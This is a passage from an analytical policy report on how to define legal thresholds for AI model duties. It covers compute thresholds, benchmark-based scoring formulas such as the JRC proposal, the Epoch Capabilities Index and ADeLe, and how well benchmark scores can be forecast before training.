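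Hooker also objects that a count of operations doesn't show how the developer used them. If two models take the same compute and only one receives safety training, both fall on the same side of a compute threshold. She lists many cases that the 2024 policies left open. Should a developer count every part of a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each piece of text through only some of its sub-networks? Who adds up the total when one company continues training a model another published? Does a product built from several models have one total or several? The Commission's later guidelines settle some of these questions for the EU, including how to count fine-tuning and synthetic data, which weakens this part of her critique.

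A single threshold also suits some kinds of model better than others. Multilingual models need more compute for each added language, while biological models need much less than general ones, which is why President Biden's order set a lower threshold for them. Hooker reports that one biological model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

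Her most fundamental objection is that nobody has shown why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. To justify either number, a regulator would have to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict loss far better than they predict performance on particular tasks, and many of them are based on fewer than 100 models. She acknowledges that some abilities, such as writing code, have improved quite predictably with scale.

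Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with an index of several measures, including benchmarks for the risks that governments name, and would focus audits on the top 5% to 10% of models each year. A relative threshold adjusts as models improve, but it makes duties that begin before training harder to apply. A developer planning a run knows how much compute it will use, but it cannot know how its finished model will rank against models that other companies have yet to release.

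### The incentive to economise

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, which Dean Ball wrote while the Biden order was in force, argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to cut a cost they already want to reduce. American banking law uses a bank's size as a trigger, and this also distorts some decisions, but banks on the whole still want to grow.

Ball expects the compute threshold to fail whether or not the government raises it. If it rises to keep up with the largest training runs, it will cover only a few big companies, and smaller ones will soon reach the same capabilities while staying below it. If it stays fixed, cheaper computing will bring much of the industry under the rules. He would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models, though he could accept reporting duties for the very largest runs.

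Heim and Koessler distinguish finding a more efficient algorithm, which is ordinary technical progress, from evading a threshold by training for less time, which produces a worse model. Erben and colleagues observe that the industry has usually used efficiency gains to train larger models, so total compute has kept rising. They still accept part of Ball's point, since they expect regulatory thresholds to steer researchers towards methods that use less compute. The incentive should be strongest for companies planning a training run just above the threshold, which could avoid the duties by accepting a slightly less capable model.

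Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives the simplest defence of compute thresholds. It argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the most advanced models, and that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. On this view, it hardly matters that some small models beat some large ones, as long as the best model is among the largest.

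### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a good test of that defence. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5, a stronger model on most tests, in August. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model than it expected to gain from another very large pre-training run. Epoch thought the fall in compute would probably be temporary.

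If Epoch is right, the more capable of two successive models from the same company used less training compute. Both models very probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's filter would have caught both. The case is therefore stronger evidence against using compute to measure capability than against using it to decide whom to question. But a threshold set just below the largest known training run might miss the most capable model of the moment.

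### Three sources of ability that the count largely misses

The EU and California both count post-training towards a model's total training compute, but it adds very little. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of post-training, in which Llama 3.1 405B was trained on selected examples, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1% of the compute for pre-training. The research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, to tune a 405-billion-parameter model towards answers that a grading model had rated as useful. This raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. For a wider range of techniques, Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

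In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws were based on it, the rest of training used little compute, and developers repeat fine-tuning too often to measure it each time. Post-training's share has since grown. It took about 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and a 2025 study that Heim co-wrote includes post-training by default. Heim and his co-authors say they would probably not have foreseen this change a year earlier. Counting post-training keeps the total accurate as its share grows, but a regulator still cannot tell from the number of operations how much capability the training added.

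A model can use extra computation when answering, either to reason at length before it replies or to produce many answers and select the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such methods can greatly change a model's risk without further training, and that current thresholds do not count them. The main exception in the EU is computation that a developer uses to generate examples for further training. Leaving out ordinary use is practical, since the amount depends on what later users are willing to pay. But a model that is harmless when it uses little computation per answer may be dangerous when it uses much more, even though its weights and training compute are unchanged.

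When a smaller model is distilled from a stronger, larger one, the EU does not count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller one's total. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a student model with 20 billion parameters then learns from five trillion tokens of text. Training the student takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even after adding the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, the student's total could stay well below 10^25 FLOP, although it owes much of its ability to a model trained with far more compute.

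Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training, because nobody can say what share of it the student has absorbed. They would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whereas the Commission counts that compute if the data is private. If the teacher is already subject to the EU's duties, somebody has assessed its abilities, but that assessment is little help when another company trains the student and publishes the weights.

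Benchmarks can expose some of these cases. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The score alone would not show whether the cause was a false declaration, a strong teacher model or a better algorithm. Erben and colleagues also suggest asking cloud companies for usage records, but doubt that the AI Act gives the authorities a clear power to demand them.

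### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Published estimates of this reduction are 3-fold, 6-fold or 60-fold a year. The table shows how each rate would change the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today.

| Fall per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
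|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | about 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | about 7 months |

After a little over two years at the slowest rate, a model with the same ability would need a tenth of the training compute set by the EU threshold. After two years at the fastest rate, it would need less than a thirtieth of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

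The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text, so their result covers pre-training and leaves out most of what developers add afterwards. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year.

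The 6-fold figure comes from a 2025 paper by Ho and different co-authors, who put results from many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated how much training compute a model needed to reach a given score. This method is closer to measuring the abilities that regulators care about, and it captures some of the gains from post-training. But it relies on outside estimates of training compute, because many leading developers no longer publish how much they use.

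In a LessWrong post in late 2025, Aaron Scher estimated that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the capability index. He based this on models from 2023 to 2025 that matched an earlier score with the least compute to date. He presented it as a quick analysis that might contain serious mistakes. A few unusual models can strongly affect such a trend, and some may owe their efficiency to distillation or to training aimed at the tests. Still, matching existing abilities with less compute is the relevant process for a regulator worried about dangerous abilities spreading to small developers, and distillation is one way it happens. The 3-fold figure is the better-supported estimate for pre-training, but it probably understates how fast a fixed compute threshold stops covering models with a particular ability.

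### Raise the threshold or lower it?

As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, even though efficient methods keep some capable models below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. The forecast assumes that investment continues to grow, and it projects a larger increase in the number of models each year.

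Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the rule. If the aim is to examine the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, whose compute has grown about fourfold a year. If the aim is to find every model with a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as the compute needed for that ability decreases. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, two years of fourfold growth would put the rising threshold at 1.6 × 10^26. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the falling one would be at 1.1 × 10^24. The two would be about 144 times apart, so no single number could serve both purposes.

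Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose. Their study is one of six that the Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, released to inform how the Commission applies the AI Act. It does not represent the Commission's position. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the current threshold of 10^25 already covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The change would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, among others. They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year, and consider tying it to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of that run's compute.

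Raising the threshold would make the regulator's workload more manageable for a time. It fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which changes as the most advanced models improve, but it gives less protection against a known dangerous capability once models can reach it with less compute. If 81 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, as forecast, the threshold would also need to rise again within a few years. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models because the Commission can still designate a model below it. To do that, the Commission needs evidence of what the model can do, which it cannot get from the compute total.

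## How could benchmark scores be turned into a legal threshold?

Benchmark results are the obvious evidence for designating a model that falls below the compute threshold. To use them, the Commission needs a rule for deciding from a set of scores whether to designate the model, and Article 51 does not provide one.

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out such a rule. It belongs to the same series as the study by Erben and colleagues, which the Joint Research Centre prepared in close collaboration with the Commission's AI Office. Neither study represents the Commission's position, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method would be a suitable technical tool under Article 51.

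### Choosing the tests

The authors want tests that are widely accepted, that the best models have not yet mastered, and that companies can download and run themselves. They want each test to measure general ability or a skill the other tests don't cover. The authors also consider cost, and as a guide they ask whether a test costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

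One proposal is to use six tests. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on many subjects. GPQA-diamond has 198 hard science questions, some of which take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test agents on software repair and machine-learning engineering. Because agent tests are expensive, companies would run only part of each, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

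The regulator would also prescribe how to run each test. On the question-and-answer tests, for example, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, and the company would average the results of three runs, except on MMLU-Pro, which it would run once. If the regulator got substantially better results with the same method, those would replace the company's.

The paper's numerical example uses only the first four tests, so its formula does not account for how well a model works as an agent.

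### From four scores to one number

Adding up raw percentages would give too much influence to tests on which scores vary widely. The paper therefore standardises the results first, subtracting the average score on each test and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval. A ten-point lead counts for more on GPQA-diamond because it is rarer there.

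Next comes principal component analysis, which is easiest to picture with only two tests. Plot each model as a point, with its standardised result on one test along the bottom and its result on the other up the side. Models that do well on one test mostly do well on the other, so the points form a long, narrow cloud rising from left to right. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its score on the first principal component. With four tests the cloud has four dimensions and nobody can draw it, but the calculation is the same. For each test i,

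Score = Σ cᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

where x is the model's result, m the average, s the standard deviation and c the weight that the analysis gives the test.

Hobbhahn and colleagues applied this to 33 models, adapting a technique that Ruan and co-authors had used to relate benchmark scores to compute. The first component accounted for 69% of the variation in the standardised scores, and the next two for 18% and 6%. They interpret the first as "general capabilities" because it weights the four tests almost equally and a model that does well on all of them scores highly on it, but they concede that nobody has fully demonstrated this. Reducing the four results to one number discards the other 31% of the variation, including cases where a model is unusually strong or weak at one kind of task.

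Since the averages and standard deviations are fixed until the next update, the calculation reduces to one line:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Each result is written as a fraction, so 70% is 0.70. The formula gives zero for a model with average results and would give 4.90 for one with perfect results.

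### Ten questions out of 198

The formula ranks models but does not set the score at which the duties begin. The regulator sets it by choosing a reference model that it considers just advanced enough to include and using that model's score as the threshold. The authors used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99.

The table works through an invented model in two versions, which differ only on GPQA-diamond.

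| Test | Multiplier | Result, version A | Contribution | Result, version B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.82 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.45 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.64 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.85 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.87 | | 1.04 |

The company owes the heavier duties for version B but not for version A. Their scores on GPQA-diamond differ by five percentage points, or ten questions, and a difference of eight questions would have been enough to trigger those duties.

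A difference of that size can easily be due to luck. If the 198 questions are a sample of all possible questions at that level, the standard error of a 45% result is about 3.5 points. Multiplying this by 3.27 gives a standard error of about 0.12 in the total, which equals version A's distance from the line. A model with version A's true ability would therefore land inside the line about one time in six. Averaging three runs reduces chance variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't correct for questions that happen to suit the model.

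Rounding also matters at this scale. The full calculation gives GPT-4o a score of 0.99, but the published formula, which uses rounded multipliers, gives it 0.98. A company whose model had the same results as GPT-4o could use the published formula and conclude that the model was just below the threshold.

The authors also describe a simpler version that puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, with weights close to a quarter each. It is easier to explain, and in their data it puts each model on the same side of the line as the main formula does. But the invented version B is inside under the main formula and would be outside under the simpler one, because its average of 63.75% is just below GPT-4o's 63.8%.

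### What the 33 models show

If the threshold is set at GPT-4o's score, nine of the 33 models meet it. Mistral Large, at 0.94, misses it by the equivalent of about three GPQA-diamond questions. Qwen2.5-72B meets it with a score of 1.11, while Llama 3.1 405B falls short at 0.52, although Meta trained it with nearly four times the EU's compute threshold. With 72 billion parameters, Qwen would have needed about 23 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold, about 50% more than Llama's 15.6 trillion. A score-based rule would therefore probably have classified these two models the opposite way from a compute-based rule.

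The data can support little more than an illustration, as the paper acknowledges. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, comes third from last because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B gets 8% on MMLU-Pro but 73% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview, which is hard to believe. The paper also fills a few gaps in the table with estimates. These rows misplace individual models and also affect the formula that everyone else would use, because its averages, standard deviations and weights are calculated partly from them.

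The ranking's robustness was checked by changing the data and comparing the new ranking with the old one. Kendall's tau, the measure used, is 1 if two rankings are identical and falls as pairs of models swap places. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, meaning that 9 of the 528 pairs had swapped. Errors of 5 points gave 0.91, or 23 pairs. Removing one test gave 0.91 to 0.93, and removing two gave 0.80 to 0.88. Working out the weights from only 3 of the 33 models still gave an average tau of 0.81.

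The study concludes that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes. That is fair for the broad order of the models, but a legal duty depends on which side of a threshold a model falls. Kendall's tau gives a swap at the bottom of the table as much weight as a swap at the threshold. Even the smallest errors tested would typically move a model's total by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large. A regulator would need to know how many models changed sides, which the study does not report.

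### Testing in stages

Running every test on every model would waste money, so the paper proposes stopping early when a model is clearly too weak. A company starts with MMLU-Pro and stops if the model scores below 65%. Otherwise, it runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only a model that passes these cut-offs has to take the remaining tests, including the costly agent tests, and receive a total score. All the percentages are illustrative.

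It is unclear whether a model is dropped at the middle stage if it fails one of the two tests or only if it fails both. Llama 3.1 405B scored 36% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, so it would be dropped if one failure is enough but would continue if both are required. The formula would have excluded it anyway, but the wording would matter to a company that had to pay for the agent tests.

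Early cut-offs can also exclude models that the formula would catch. A model built mainly for mathematics and programming might score 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH-level-5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its total would be 1.87, far above the threshold, but its MMLU-Pro score would exclude it at the first stage. To catch specialised models, a regulator would have to let a high score on a later test override a low one on MMLU-Pro.

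### How long a test lasts

A benchmark is useful only while the models of interest get some of its problems right and others wrong. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. By late 2026, HumanEval was five years old, GPQA-diamond three and MMLU-Pro two. In February 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might no longer separate the best models and that MMLU-Pro might be nearly saturated. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 95% on MATH-level-5 in their data. Of these four benchmarks, they called only GPQA-diamond clearly unsaturated.

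At least one agent test has not lasted any better. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

Harder tests stay useful for less time than one might expect. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable because Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in between. Still, the test went from nearly too hard to too easy in 14 months, slightly longer than two of the six-month update cycles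 that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

At each update the regulator would retire any saturated test, meaning one on which the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the ceiling. This rule retires tests very late. The three highest HumanEval results in the paper's data are 97%, 95% and 94%, so the test stays in the basket even though the authors suspect it no longer separates the best models. On FrontierMath Tier 4 a single problem is worth 2.3 points, so the test would be retired only once three models had each solved all 43. If a test contains faulty items, even a perfect model may never get close enough to the nominal ceiling. The regulator could lower the ceiling in such cases under the proposal, but this would replace the fixed rule with the regulator's judgement.

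### A line that moves with the best models

At each update, the regulator would also reset the threshold to fall between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. Someone therefore has to decide which models count as most advanced before the formula can classify anything. The formula then applies that decision consistently and lets companies check how their own models would be classified.

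The threshold would rise quickly. The paper sets it at GPT-4o for data from February 2025, but describes o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic by July. Its table includes neither model, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1, with a score of 2.79. Raising the threshold to that score would leave two of the nine models covered. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 would no longer be covered, even though they had not changed.

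This follows from the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, not from a mistake in the method. It also lets a regulator with limited staff concentrate on models whose abilities are new. Once a better model is widely available, an older one gives an attacker little extra help, and defenders have had time to adapt. That is plausible for hacking, where companies can use newer models to find and repair the flaws an older model could exploit. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since a pathogen that was dangerous in 2025 will still be dangerous in 2027. And if the developer has published the weights, as DeepSeek has, more people may have a copy when the duties end than when they began.

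The alternative is an absolute threshold, set at the level of ability where a particular harm becomes feasible and kept there as models improve. More models would cross it every year, as they do with a fixed compute threshold. A total from Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula is a poor basis for such a threshold because it depends on which tests are in the basket. Once the regulator replaces a test, the multipliers change and a total of 0.99 no longer represents the same level of ability. To keep the threshold at the same level, the regulator would have to run the old reference model on the new tests, which is possible only if the developer still offers that model.

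### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An absolute line needs a scale that outlasts individual tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build one by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. They assume that each model m has a single capability C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability:

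score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If a test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 12%, and a model with a capability of 150 about 88%.

A computer estimates all these quantities together by finding the values that best fit the known results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 results for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, by contrast, needs a result for every test.

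Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It describes the index as an independent product, although Google DeepMind funded the paper and two Google DeepMind staff co-wrote it. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. For convenience, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The numbers have no meaning on their own, but they correspond to expected test results. On OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test, Epoch AI records 6% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has an index of 129, and 87% for GPT-5.

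The next table compares the index with the totals from the Joint Research Centre example.

| Model | Total in the proposal's example | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 134.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.78 | 133.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 129.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 128.4 to 129.1, depending on version |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024) | 0.94 | 128.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 128.1 |
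| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | 138.0 |

The two mostly agree, and the index shows that the example badly misplaced DeepSeek-R1. A law that named only "GPT-4o" as its legal threshold would leave the status of Mistral Large 2 undecided, because the table places that model above the May 2024 version of GPT-4o but below the November one.

With such an index, a regulator could set a fixed threshold of, say, 140 and keep it even as individual tests are replaced. A threshold set relative to the best models would have to keep rising. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, which is about 13 points a year on the present scale, or six to seven points at each six-monthly update.

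However, a model's score on the index can change without any new test of that model. Epoch AI fits its statistical model to all the data at once, so a new result for one AI model can slightly shift the scores of others. Epoch AI may also revise the two reference points. A company whose model is close to the threshold could therefore gain or lose legal duties because someone else tested a different model. The regulator could prevent this by freezing one edition of the index for a set period. It would also have to control how benchmarks are added to the data, because splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty almost doubles its weight.

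Different collections of tests rank models in a similar order, but not an identical one. *Messier* (2026), a dataset of results from AI agents, ranked 74 models by applying a simpler version of the same technique to its own collection of benchmarks. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's, where 1 would mean the same order. This correlation supports the broad ranking, but the two rankings could still disagree about many models near a legal threshold.

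The index is least certain for the newest models, which matter most under a relative threshold. Anthropic built its own version from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to track its progress up to Claude Mythos Preview. It reported in that model's April 2026 system card that most of the benchmarks were too easy to determine the model's score precisely. A different but equally reasonable choice of tests could raise or lower the score. A regulator with six public tests is unlikely to score such a model more precisely than Anthropic did with hundreds.

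A legal threshold only requires ranking models, and a ranking may be the best information benchmarks can provide. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a higher score usually means a better model, but that equal differences in score need not mean equal differences in ability. If so, a regulator can more easily defend the claim that a model is above the threshold than justify a safety margin of five points below it.

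### Does one number capture danger?

Both approaches assume that a general score indicates something about the specific abilities lawmakers fear. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tested part of this assumption by running a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The first component, which again looked like general capability, captured about half the variation. A weaker second component was higher for models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so the paper calls it "Claudiness".

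The large first component has two possible explanations. One underlying ability may drive success on most tasks, so a model that improves at mathematics also improves at hacking. Or the tasks may need separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. The post treats "Claudiness" as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic's focus on programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

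If one ability drives performance in every field, a regulator can reasonably treat a general score as a warning of danger in fields nobody has tested. But if developers build abilities separately, a company could make a model very good at attacking computers without raising its general score much. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable in their own field. It also publishes a separate index for cyber skills, which uses tests that the general one leaves out and covers some models that have no general score. The cyber index is more relevant to a law aimed at cyber attacks.

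### Measuring a model without comparing it to others

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) starts by rating tasks rather than models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) define 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other minds. Each scale has a written guide for rating how much a task demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions and tasks from 20 benchmarks because paying people to do it would have cost too much. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with a consensus among five people.

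A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To measure knowledge of natural sciences, researchers take the questions whose other demands are no higher, plot the success rate at each level and fit a curve. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3. It answered 62% of those questions correctly, a score that would fall below 40% if someone repeated the hardest questions 500 times. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because the success rate at each level would not change. It would also stay the same if other companies released better models, and an absolute legal threshold needs a measure that is stable in both ways.

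The ADeLe Team objects to principal component analysis because its results depend on which models are in the data. The analysis picks up abilities on which models differ, so it misses those that almost every model has or almost every model lacks. Suppose that by 2027 every leading model could guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Their scores on a test of that skill would be similar, so the test would contribute little to the main component, even though regulators would care about that skill most. Psychologists can use such methods on people because human abilities change slowly and decades of work have produced a broad range of tests. With AI models, one study found three underlying factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The team makes the same objection to the Epoch index, whose scale also depends on the models and tests in the data.

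Hobbhahn and colleagues admit that populations of models and tests are volatile. Their test with most of the models removed does not answer the objection, because the remaining models came from the same generation. But the objection is weaker against a relative threshold than an absolute one. Identifying the most advanced models already requires comparing models with one another, so a method that measures the differences between them suits a law that applies to those models, but not one that depends on whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing.

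ADeLe also has gaps. The first version covers only text and dates from March 2025, before the current generation of agents. Few of the benchmark questions demanded much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so those scales rest on less evidence. But ADeLe seems to measure something real, since it can predict which unfamiliar tasks a model will fail. For GPT-4o, predictions on types of task absent from the predictor's training data scored 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

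*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), part of the Joint Research Centre's series, proposes using ADeLe for the first tier of the AI Act, to decide which models count as general-purpose. A conference paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out the method, which measures a model in four domains, such as comprehension and reasoning, and combines the results into one measure of generality. Before ADeLe could be used for dangerous capabilities, experts would have to write rating guides for hacking and making biological weapons, because none of its 18 scales measures those skills. The regulator would then have to decide which level is dangerous, and whether succeeding half the time is the right standard when a single success could do great harm.

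## How well can benchmark scores be forecast before a model is trained?

A score threshold can trigger legal duties before a model is trained only if somebody can predict the model's score. The EU already accepts forecast scores from a provider that contests its classification, and a law that used high scores to trigger early duties would depend on forecasts far more. Developers can predict some properties of an untrained model very accurately, but their predictions get worse the more closely those properties relate to the abilities that worry lawmakers.

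### Three forecasts in a chain

Predicting a dangerous ability takes three steps. The developer first predicts the model's loss from its planned training compute. It then uses that loss, or the results of smaller models, to predict a benchmark score. Finally, someone must judge what a model with that score would enable a person to do, such as break into a hospital's network.

The first step usually relies on a curve of this form:

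L(C) = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. The developer trains several small models, finds the values of E, A and α that best fit their losses, and extends the curve to the planned compute. This works well partly because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so random variations cancel out, and partly because pre-training directly minimizes the loss.

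Benchmark scores have neither advantage. A test may contain only a few hundred questions, and scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a small error in estimating a model's capability can become a large error in forecasting its score. In the earlier example of an invented test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a forecaster who expects a capability of 140, plus or minus three points, would have to allow for any score from 35% to 65%. At an expected capability of 155, the same margin of error gives a range of only 92% to 97%. Scores are therefore hardest to forecast in the range where the test best distinguishes between models.

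*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a short review of the field, says that forecasts of benchmark scores share the difficulties of loss forecasts and add to them, because developers now train in several stages and test on many benchmarks. More encouragingly, it reports that Mayilvahanan and co-authors found that models with the same loss and the same pre-training data have the same capability, even if they differ in size and design. But this finding doesn't apply if a company improves its pre-training data for the next model.

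The third step has the least evidence behind it, because studies of what people achieve with a model's help are slow and rare.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's results. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on the model that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from models trained with at most a thousandth. It recorded the HumanEval forecast before training finished, using only information available before the run.

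OpenAI extrapolated the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. It assumed that the average of the negative logarithm of this rate falls as a power of compute:

−average of log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

Such a law can predict a high score from low ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose a small model solves 13.5% of a set of equally hard problems, so the negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is 2. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies that logarithm by 0.6, a thousandfold increase reduces it to 0.43, which means a pass rate of 65%. However, the forecast is sensitive to the multiplier. The pass rate would be 58% with a multiplier of 0.65 and 72% with one of 0.55. Results from small models give only an approximate multiplier, and the error compounds with each further tenfold increase in compute.

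OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was close to the actual result, and most of the others were almost as accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Leaving out the hardest problems made the forecast possible, since there is no trend to extend when a model never succeeds. It also limits what the result shows about dangerous abilities, because a regulator mainly wants to know about tasks that earlier models could not do.

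OpenAI also reported that it could not predict some abilities. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tests on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge from the odds whether a bet was sensible, ignoring whether the bet won. Scores on this task had fallen as models grew, so anyone extending the trend would have forecast a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

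OpenAI published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders could not check the method in advance. Still, the forecast shows that a company with its own series of comparable models can sometimes predict a particular score before an expensive training run.

### The probability of the wrong answers

Multiple-choice results have been harder to predict from scale than programming results, even though multiple-choice tests look simpler. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five model families and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), and traced the problem to how multiple-choice tests turn a model's probabilities into a score.

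A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including each answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. The model scores a point if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly over three wrong answers, giving each 0.2, but scores nothing if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster who perfectly predicted the probability of the correct answer would therefore still not know the score.

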